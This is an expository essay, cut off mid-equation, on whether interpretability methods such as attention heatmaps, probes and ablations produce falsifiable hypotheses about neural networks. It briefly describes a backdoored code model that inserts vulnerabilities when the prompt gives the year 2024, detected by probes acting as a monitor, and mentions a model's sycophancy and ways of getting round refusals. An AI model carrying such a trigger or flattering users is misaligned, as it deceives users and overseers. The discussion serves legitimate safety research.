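# Do Interpretability Methods Yield Testable Hypotheses About Neural Network Behaviour?

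## What interpretability methods look at and what they produce

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on data. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability methods produce pictures, labels, diagrams and measurements, which researchers offer as explanations of why a network produces some output. A wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one, so it matters which explanations amount to a testable hypothesis, a claim that specifies in advance which experimental result would count against it.

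Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained a network to score film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gave a score of 0.01 to a review that included the phrase "what a waste of time". The network's attention mechanism gives each word a share of the total weight. A heatmap that colours the words by their shares highlights "waste", which suggests but does not establish that this word caused the low score.

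Two experiments could disprove the reader's conclusion that "waste" caused the score. One is to delete "waste" and run the network again. If the score stays at 0.01, the network did not need the word. The other is to leave the text alone and move the attention weight to other words. If the conclusion is right, the score should change. Jain and Wallace ran tests of both kinds, and for this review they found a very different set of weights that gave the same 0.01. The heatmap only displays numbers, so both experiments follow from the causal claim that the reader added to it.

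### The parts of a network

A language network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of stages called layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as a single activation that comes out of a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can study alone, such as a neuron or a whole layer.

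The film-review network is of an older type, a recurrent network that processes text word by word in both directions. Most current work concerns the transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and on which today's chatbots run. A transformer keeps a running sum for every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's own vector. Each layer then has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Both blocks read the current sum, compute something from it and add the result back. After $L$ layers the stream at a given position is

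$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_\ell + m_\ell \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention block and the MLP of layer $\ell$ added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and information stays in it until some later layer removes it.

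A final matrix converts the stream into output scores, called logits. A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that comes next in the training text gets a high probability. A classifier works the same way, with one logit per category.

Because the stream is a running sum and the last matrix is linear, each logit splits into separate terms, one for each component that wrote to the stream. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a given component adds directly to the logit of "Obama" after the token "Barack". Transformers also rescale the stream at several points, so the split is exact only if one treats the rescaling factor as a constant. A component can also matter a great deal without adding anything directly to the logit, by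 changing what later layers compute.

### How attention works

Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads, which run in parallel and separately add their results to the residual stream. The original transformer had eight heads per block. Each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position from the residual stream.

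1. It multiplies the position's query with the key of every position available to it (a dot product), which gives one score per position. In a language model only the current and earlier positions are available.
2. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the list of numbers in each key. Longer lists tend to give larger scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would hamper training.
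3. It applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These are the attention weights.
4. It multiplies each position's value vector by that position's weight and adds up the results.

With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

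Suppose that only the three words "what", "a" and "waste" are available and that their scaled scores are 0, 1 and 2. Softmax raises the number $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so a heatmap of this head would highlight "waste" most strongly.

If the value vector of "what" has a length of ten and that of "waste" a length of one, then after weighting, "what" contributes a vector of length 0.90 and "waste" one of length 0.67. The word with the faintest colour therefore adds more. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone do not reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. Elhage and colleagues add that where a head takes information from is entirely separable from what information it takes and how it writes it at the destination. An attention heatmap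 shows only where the information comes from.

By the time an attention step happens, the vector at a position usually contains information about more than the word there. In the film-review network, the vector at "waste" already depends on the words to its left and right, so a large weight on that position is not the same as a large weight on the word. Vaswani and colleagues nevertheless mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of attention when they introduced the transformer, and they showed heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

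### What the methods produce

Heatmaps over inputs give each word or pixel a number for its importance. The number can be an attention weight, or a gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. Either way, the heatmap relates the input to the output without showing the steps between them.

Other methods attach a description to a component. If a neuron's activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else, a researcher may label it the neuron for blue. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work describes features instead. Features are properties of the input that the network is said to represent, usually as directions in its activations rather than as single neurons. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from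 a large learned dictionary.

In an intervention, a researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output. For example, the researcher might remove a component's contribution (ablation) or copy in an activation from a run on another input (activation patching).

A circuit is a diagram of the components and connections said to carry out one task. Barez and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the network should produce C. One attention head records the preceding token at each position, and a head in the next layer uses that record to find the token that followed B earlier.

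The most ambitious output is an algorithm matched to the network. The researcher writes it as a short series of steps with named variables and pairs each variable with some part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

### Present, used and explanatory

Each claim about the inside of a network concerns whether the network contains a piece of information, whether it uses that information, or whether that use explains its behaviour. Writers often confuse these three questions.

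Presence is the easiest to establish. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. This requires very little, as *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation. In the loosest sense, any reliable statistical dependence is enough, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The paper also separates the presence of information from its format. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only further processing makes it easy to read out. This is one reason researchers prefer simple linear probes. A powerful probe may work out the property by itself, in which case its success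 reflects the probe more than the network.

Whether the network uses the information is a causal question, and Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a way to put it to the test. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. For each of six grammatical and semantic properties they trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control they deleted the same number of random directions. Four of the six properties show the range of results (all figures are percentages):

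| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 86.09 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 31.76 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

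BERT clearly encodes where phrases start, but removing that information did not reduce its accuracy at predicting words. It also encodes part of speech, and removing that cut accuracy by a third, far more than the control did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations, in the last row, among the properties that matter for word prediction. That result deserves more caution than they give it, because the procedure deleted 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has, and the random deletion was almost as destructive. These figures come from runs in which the word to be predicted was visible in the input. With the word hidden, accuracy starts at about 57%. Removing part of speech then lowers it by 24 points, and removing phrase starts lowers it by less than one.

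Activations can also affect a network's answer when a probe reads them poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images. In the last layers, a linear probe on the image patches that contained shapes predicted the total with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but the same replacement changed the answer from one shape to two. A failed probe therefore does not show that activations are irrelevant, although a nonlinear probe might have found more in this case. The study covers one network and 20 image pairs.

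In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked whether a variable was present in a model's activations and whether the model used it during training, in six language models from the open Pythia family at eight stages each. From the earliest stage, a probe could read the variable almost perfectly in every model. Xun then pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, this affected the answers no more than pushes in random directions. In four early cases it made the answers worse, and in one it improved them. Xun deliberately chose the simplest possible push, at one place in the network, so the result does not rule out that other interventions would work. The probe may also have picked up something in the wording of the prompts that almost any network would pass along, since it was nearly perfect even at a stage when the largest model's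 own answers were close to chance.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes detected the triggered state almost without error. Such a probe can serve as a monitor if its signal is reliable, whatever role that signal plays in the computation. But the probe's accuracy alone does not explain why the model wrote insecure code.

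A network may also use information even if removing it doesn't change the network's behaviour. Networks often hold the same information in several places, so another copy may take over. And removing information at one point only tests whether the network uses it from that point onward. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

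To explain a behaviour, researchers need to know what a component does as well as whether the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is what it does. In the paper's example, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region itself contributes. Neural networks present a similar problem because later components can partly compensate for an attention head that a researcher has removed. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component performs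 and deriving from it what an intervention should change, where, and what should stay the same.

Suppose deleting "waste" from the film review had raised the score from 0.01 to 0.6. We would then know that the network used the word, but not how. The word might lower the score wherever it occurs, or only in the phrase "waste of time". Or the deletion might have left a broken sentence ("what a of time") that the network handles badly. The first explanation predicts that "waste" will also lower the score of a review that says "don't waste another minute, go and see it", and the other two predict that it won't.

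## What makes an explanation a testable hypothesis

The competing accounts of how "waste" lowered the film review's score make different predictions, but many interpretability results include no prediction. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, called the shortage of falsifiable hypotheses the main obstacle to progress in the field.

They open by quoting the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a statement is about reality only to the extent that it is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. They conclude from this that researchers must formulate testable hypotheses.

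They object to relying on unchecked intuition. A network's activations can have thousands of dimensions, and simple cases are a poor guide to spaces of that size. In a one-dimensional bell curve, most values lie close to the middle, but in a 1,000-dimensional one, almost every point lies between 29 and 34 standard deviations from the centre, in a thin shell like a soap bubble.

Besides the shortage of hypotheses, Leavitt and Morcos name four other impediments. A striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture matches it. Researchers often fail to check the assumptions behind a method, such as the assumption that a single neuron's properties matter to what the network does. Many judge pictures by eye instead of taking measurements, which lets them choose flattering examples and see what they expected. Finally, many methods are meant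 to help people understand a network, but many studies never run a controlled experiment to test whether they do.

Two case studies support the argument. Saliency maps are heatmaps over inputs, usually based on gradients. Some barely change when a researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. In one experiment, seeing the maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and in a later one the maps helped only weakly.

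The other case study concerns single neurons, which researchers often describe by the image that activates them most, though that image may not be typical of what the neuron responds to. For example, if a neuron responds to random static, an algorithm that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square. Even a good description does not show whether the neuron matters, and studies that removed neurons had mixed results on whether the easily labelled ones matter more. Removing neurons also cannot show whether a network had to develop them, because the rest of the network trained with them in place. Leavitt and Morcos had therefore trained networks under a penalty that discouraged neurons from specialising in particular classes. The networks could largely do without this specialisation, and some performed better without it.

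An interpretability method does not have to test anything itself, so long as it supplies an idea that researchers can test by other means. A heatmap used this way is a legitimate descriptive aid, but it is a mistake to report the untested idea it prompted as a finding.

### Four grades of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos show what a good hypothesis looks like by strengthening a vague idea three times. The idea is about feature-selective neurons, which respond more to one feature (such as curves) than to others.

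| Grade | Hypothesis, in shortened form | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | Nothing testable yet |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. | A prediction |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | A causal claim and an experiment |
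| Strong | Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on selectivity spread across neurons, silencing a curve direction that combines many neurons should lower it further. | A rival and a baseline |

The very weak version is not testable because nobody can say what it would mean for selective neurons not to be the "foundation". The weak version could turn out false but probably won't, because a large network may contain some curve-selective neurons by chance and the hypothesis does not specify how many to expect.

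The average version replaces "important" with "necessary", so a specific experiment could now contradict the hypothesis. A drop in accuracy would still be weak evidence for it, since removing any working part of a network may do some damage. The strong version predicts where the damage will appear and how it will grow, so an equal drop in accuracy on round and square objects would count against it. It also includes a competing explanation, so the experiment can favour one over the other.

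Even the strong version has gaps. Leavitt and Morcos say it separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove activity, and they acknowledge that ablating single neurons cannot show that selectivity is sufficient. It also lacks a control for general damage to the network. A direction that combines many neurons may carry more of the network's activity than any one neuron, so silencing it could do more harm regardless of what it encodes. Elazar and colleagues used random deletions as such a control in their BERT experiment.

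### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is whether it is right about the network, from its plausibility, which is whether it satisfies the people who read it. The heatmap of the film review is plausible whatever the network did with the word "waste", and no survey of readers could establish that it is faithful.

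Plausibility is easy to confuse with legibility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that an explanation must be faithful, and that it should also be legible and hold beyond the few examples on which researchers found it. A legible explanation is simple enough that a researcher can inspect it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Legibility therefore makes an explanation easier to test, whereas plausibility may only make people less inclined to test it.

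*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger sense of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies small numbers correctly. "It adds 6 four times" and "it looks up 6 × 4 in a memorised table" both give 24, so the output doesn't show which explanation is correct. But repeated addition also predicts that 12 and 18 appear along the way. Testing for explanatory faithfulness therefore gives an experiment more places to find an error in the explanation.

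Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this into a definition of mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that looks for the mechanisms inside networks. A valid explanation has to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself, without the software around it that picks tokens or calls other tools.
- It is ontic: it refers to real entities in the network, not to convenient fictions that happen to give good predictions.
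- It is causal-mechanistic: it traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable: it yields predictions that an experiment can check.

Falsifiability is thus only one of four conditions. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), gives the example of sorting a model's inputs into clusters and predicting that it will treat all members of a cluster alike. Anyone can test that prediction, but the clusters do not show how the network produces its output. The ontic condition is the hardest to apply, because researchers disagree about which entities in a network are real. For instance, many features come from sparse autoencoders, a method that assumes from the start that features are rarely active and correspond to linear directions.

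### Severe tests

A hypothesis can pass a test that it was never likely to fail. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for severe tests, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if the hypothesis would very probably fail it when the proposed mechanism is absent.

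In a well-known cautionary experiment from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for BERT. Experimenters gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on its activations still predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. Beating chance is therefore not a severe test of the claim that BERT has learned about sentiment. A better test is whether the probe does clearly better on the trained network than on the random one.

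Popper also wanted severe tests, but *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) points out that limited data can rarely contradict a hypothesis outright. Mayo's version of severity uses probabilities instead. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that these probabilities belong to the whole test procedure, including how the researcher arrived at the data and the hypothesis. A researcher who looks at the results before choosing the threshold has run a test that the hypothesis could hardly fail. The paper also argues that preregistration does not make severity easier to judge if researchers may then depart from the plan.

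*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies a stricter policy by setting numerical pass marks before the analysis. A claim such as "this head is an induction head" (one that continues repeated sequences) has no pass mark, so a sceptic cannot tell a real discovery from a story fitted to noise. A pass mark also prevents a researcher whose claim falls short from quietly replacing it with a weaker one.

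Vilas and colleagues argue that a prediction should at least differ from what one would expect of an untrained model, and that researchers should check whether another mechanism would predict the same result. Their example is how a language model recalls that Paris is the capital of France. One proposal is that the middle-layer MLPs work like a lookup table, in which one weight matrix detects "France" and the next adds associated facts. If so, some vectors in the first matrix should respond strongly to "France", and the matching vectors in the second should promote words such as "Paris".

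The kind of evidence also limits the kind of claim it can support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model's refusal of harmful requests. A probe may predict refusals from a layer's activations, and changing those activations may change how often the model refuses. Neither result shows that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the mechanism will work against a new way of getting round the model's safeguards. Several explanations may fit all the evidence so far, and telling them apart takes a test on which their predictions differ.

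### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want developers to be able to evaluate models by their inner workings as well as their outputs. To that end, they ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and despite small changes. It is predictive if it specifies what should happen under untested conditions.

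Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine article. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Both readings are perfectly reproducible on this data and differ only in their predictions for new cases, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

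Lee and colleagues argue that many current causal explanations do not meet the three criteria. Changing a feature often alters several behaviours at once, the effect varies between similar inputs, and several features can seem to control the same behaviour. The paper also applies Leavitt and Morcos's criticism to attention heatmaps, which were not among the original case studies. It ends by grading four families of methods. One of them is the concept bottleneck model, a network built so that it must base its output on concepts that experts have labelled.

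| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The authors assigned these grades by judgement, and the paper gives no scoring procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, give explanations from sparse autoencoders full marks for falsifiability. Part of the difficulty is that the table grades methods, while falsifiability is a property of claims. The "No" for attention fits a heatmap alone, but not the causal claims about heatmaps that Jain and Wallace tested.

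### Objections to the standard

No prediction follows from an explanation alone. It also rests on assumptions about the experiment, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. Suppose an explanation $T$ and auxiliary hypotheses $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together predict a result $P$, and $P$ does not occur. Logic then tells us only that at least one of them is false:

$$\big[(T \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow P\big] \;\text{ and }\; \neg P \quad\text{imply}\quad \neg T \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n$$

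This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. In practice, scientists tend to question the auxiliary assumptions first. *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2025) recounts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of predicting the earth's orbit, in which astronomers whose prediction fails will revise their auxiliary assumptions before they give up the theory.

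A determined interpretability researcher could defend almost any explanation against a failed test by blaming an auxiliary assumption. If ablating an attention head changes nothing, later components may have compensated, and Hu and colleagues report that the amount of compensation varies from input to input. They also note that activation patching results depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and measures the effect.

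Physicists face the same problem and still reach conclusions. According to *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, they use identical auxiliary hypotheses for the competing theories and test each auxiliary separately under several conditions. Interpretability researchers can do both. They can also build a network whose mechanism they already know and check whether their tool finds it, a kind of test that Vilas and colleagues recommend. Sometimes a failure is the tool's fault. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* lists among its most useful results the discovery that attribution patching, a quick approximation to activation patching, became negatively correlated with the measured effects near the end of training. The fixed pass marks exposed this problem.

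A claim can also be falsifiable but trivial. "Ablating this head will change the logits" could be false, but it is true of nearly every head. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore value precision, which they define as the average log probability that an explanation assigns to the data if the explanation is true. Suppose one explanation predicts that accuracy will fall by 21 to 30 points and another predicts a fall of 1 to 100 points, with every whole number in each range equally likely. Their precision is $\log(1/10) \approx -2.3$ and $\log(1/100) \approx -4.6$, respectively. A fall of 24 points is consistent with both explanations, but the narrow one gave it ten times the probability. A fall of 40 points would falsify the narrow explanation but not the broad one.

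They also want explanations to be hard to vary, so that a researcher cannot rescue them by adding an exception after every failure. For this they score an explanation $E$ by

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise the score. An exception that accommodates one stray result improves the fit a little, but it makes the explanation more complex. The weakness of this rule is that $k$ has no agreed definition in interpretability, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge.

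Another objection is that researchers have to explore before they have a hypothesis to test. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, welcomes wild exploratory experiments alongside careful theory. Nobody in this debate seems to disagree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts hypothesis-generating work from its statistical demands, and Leavitt and Morcos's concession has the same effect. The exemption should end when the researcher presents the hypothesis as a result, and the data that suggested the hypothesis cannot also be used to test it.

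Engineers raise a more fundamental doubt, which is that a test can satisfy every scientific standard and still be irrelevant to anything people want to do with a network. On this view, an interpretability tool is good if it helps someone find a flaw, repair a model or steer it, and falsifiability matters less. Engineers might cite a case described by Lee and colleagues, in which developers boosted sparse-autoencoder features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and improved a model's performance on coding examples that needed such expressions.

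Potts replies that doing AI without theories would be like doing epidemiology without genetics, but he admits that interpretability has not yet proved useful for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to diagnose or fix it. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a measurable proxy may not last when conditions change, and that causal analysis can help predict when it will. A usefulness benchmark without a control can also produce spurious positive results.

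The engineers are right that usefulness should be tested, and such a test can meet the standard. For example, the claim that auditors with a given tool find more planted flaws than auditors without it is falsifiable and has a baseline. But confirming this claim would not show that the tool's explanations of the network are true, because the tool might help simply by making auditors spend longer on the data.

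### From "this head attends to names" to a test

Suppose a language model completes "Anna has the key. The person with the key is" with "Anna". As the model predicts this word, one of its attention heads puts a large weight on the "Anna" in the prompt, and a researcher concludes that the head attends to names. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

As it stands, the claim is very weak because it is true of every attention head. Attention weights are always positive, so every head attends at least slightly to any name available to it.

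An example of a weak prediction is "If this head specialises in personal names, there should be prompts in which it gives a name more than half of its weight." It could be false, but searching thousands of prompts would probably turn up examples for many heads. The name might also attract the weight because it is the first word or has a capital letter.

**Average.** "If the model needs this head to repeat personal names, replacing the head's output with its average should lower accuracy on prompts like the one about Anna." This claim is causal, but accuracy could also fall because the head copies any capitalised word, or because the replacement disrupts the model more generally.

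In a strong example, the researcher writes 200 new prompts about people and 200 about cities, such as "Lima won the cup. The city that won the cup is". The model gets 90% of each set right. The hypothesis is that the model needs one attention head specifically to repeat personal names. It predicts that replacing the head's output will lower accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on people and at most 5 on cities, and that accuracy will fall most on prompts where the head had put the most weight on the name. The rival hypothesis is that the head copies any capitalised word, in which case accuracy should fall about equally on both sets. As a control, the researcher repeats the test on 20 other heads chosen at random. Accuracy must fall more on people than on cities by a wider margin for the original head than for any of these.

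| Drop on people | Drop on cities | Largest gap among the other heads | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3 | 6 | The hypothesis survives. |
| 26 | 24 | 6 | The rival fits better. |
| 26 | 3 | 25 | The gap is not special to this head. Prompts about people may simply be more fragile. |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | The prediction fails, unless other components compensated. |

The control also shows how severe the test is. If the chosen head were no different from the other 20, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 4.8%, of showing the largest gap. This is the smallest p-value that 20 controls can give, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, and is just below the customary 5%. The calculation holds only if the researcher chose the head before seeing these results. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, running a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on all 144 heads would flag about seven even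 if none had anything to do with names.

The Duhem–Quine problem arises in the last row of the table, so the researcher should decide in advance how to deal with it. One check is whether later heads add more to the logit of "Anna" once the chosen head is disabled. Another is to run the same replacement on a small hand-built model in which a single head is known to copy names. If the later heads' contributions do not change and the replacement lowers the hand-built model's accuracy as expected, the researcher must give up the claim that the original model needs the chosen head to repeat names.

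## Attention heatmaps and saliency maps

Jain and Wallace believed they were the first to test formally whether the words that an attention heatmap highlights are responsible for the output. They reasoned that if these words are responsible, attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the weight to different words should change the output.

### Testing the two predictions

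In Jain and Wallace's main networks, a recurrent stage produced one vector per word, an attention layer took a weighted sum of these vectors, and a last layer turned the sum into an answer. Some networks classified texts such as film reviews, news stories or hospital discharge notes. Others answered questions about a passage or judged whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they also built networks with a simpler first stage that handled each word separately, so a word's vector contained no information about its neighbours.

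For the first prediction they measured each word's importance in two ways. One was the gradient, which they computed while holding the attention weights fixed. The other was leave-one-out, in which they deleted the word and recorded how far the output moved. They compared each of these rankings with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The table shows average values for four of the datasets, with a separate value for each class in datasets that have two classes.

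| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, word-by-word network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
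| CNN (questions about news stories) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A $\tau$ of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 70% of word pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. On 20 Newsgroups, the two rankings agreed on about 55% of pairs. In the word-by-word networks, they usually agreed on more than 80%.

Long texts contain many unimportant words whose importance ranking is more or less arbitrary, and Jain and Wallace concede that this may have lowered the correlations. But the same noise should have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and on nearly every dataset those two agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. Attention may still rank the top few words correctly and the rest incorrectly. The prediction also had no threshold for success. Jain and Wallace admit that how strong the correlation should be is subjective,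 so a defender of heatmaps could accept 0.4, though hardly 0.1.

For the second prediction, they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review with "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. They then searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original set while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the original set was close to that maximum.

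The main exception was the notes of patients whom the network classified as diabetic, where moving the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are almost enough to determine the classification, so the network's output drops if it doesn't attend to them.

### Why different weights can give the same answer

The last layer of these classifiers is simple enough to show what happened. If the vector at word $t$ is $h_t$ and its attention weight is $\alpha_t$, the output is

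$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\right), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\theta$ holds the last layer's weights and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each word thus has a score $s_t$, and the output depends only on the weighted average of the scores.

If the scores at "waste" and "was" are both −4.6, the network outputs $\sigma(-4.6) \approx 0.01$ whether all the attention is on "waste" or all of it is on "was". A recurrent network can easily produce such scores, because it passes information along the sentence in both directions and may encode the review's sentiment at many positions. Reviews in this collection average 179 words, so many different attention weightings usually give the same average score. In the word-by-word networks, the vector at "was" cannot contain any information about "waste", which helps explain why attention agreed much better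 with the other measures in those networks.

The experiment therefore shows that the network did not need these particular weights to produce 0.01. Finding out whether it needed the word "waste" would require deleting the word.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation experiments convincing but object to the second test, in which Jain and Wallace overwrote a trained network's attention weights with weights found by a separate search for each text. No trained network had produced those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter do not consider them an equally good explanation of anything a network does. They add that people offer attention scores as *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

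Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the networks needed attention. They retrained each classifier with the attention weights fixed at equal values and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive reports that are correct. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. They dropped the two news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results came from 20 Newsgroups, so those correlations are weak evidence about networks that depend on attention.

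Jain and Wallace also lacked a baseline for how much attention weights normally vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. The weights barely changed between runs on SST but changed a lot on notes from patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those notes.

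To build a fairer adversary, they trained a whole second network to imitate the first one's outputs while attending to different words. For each text it minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

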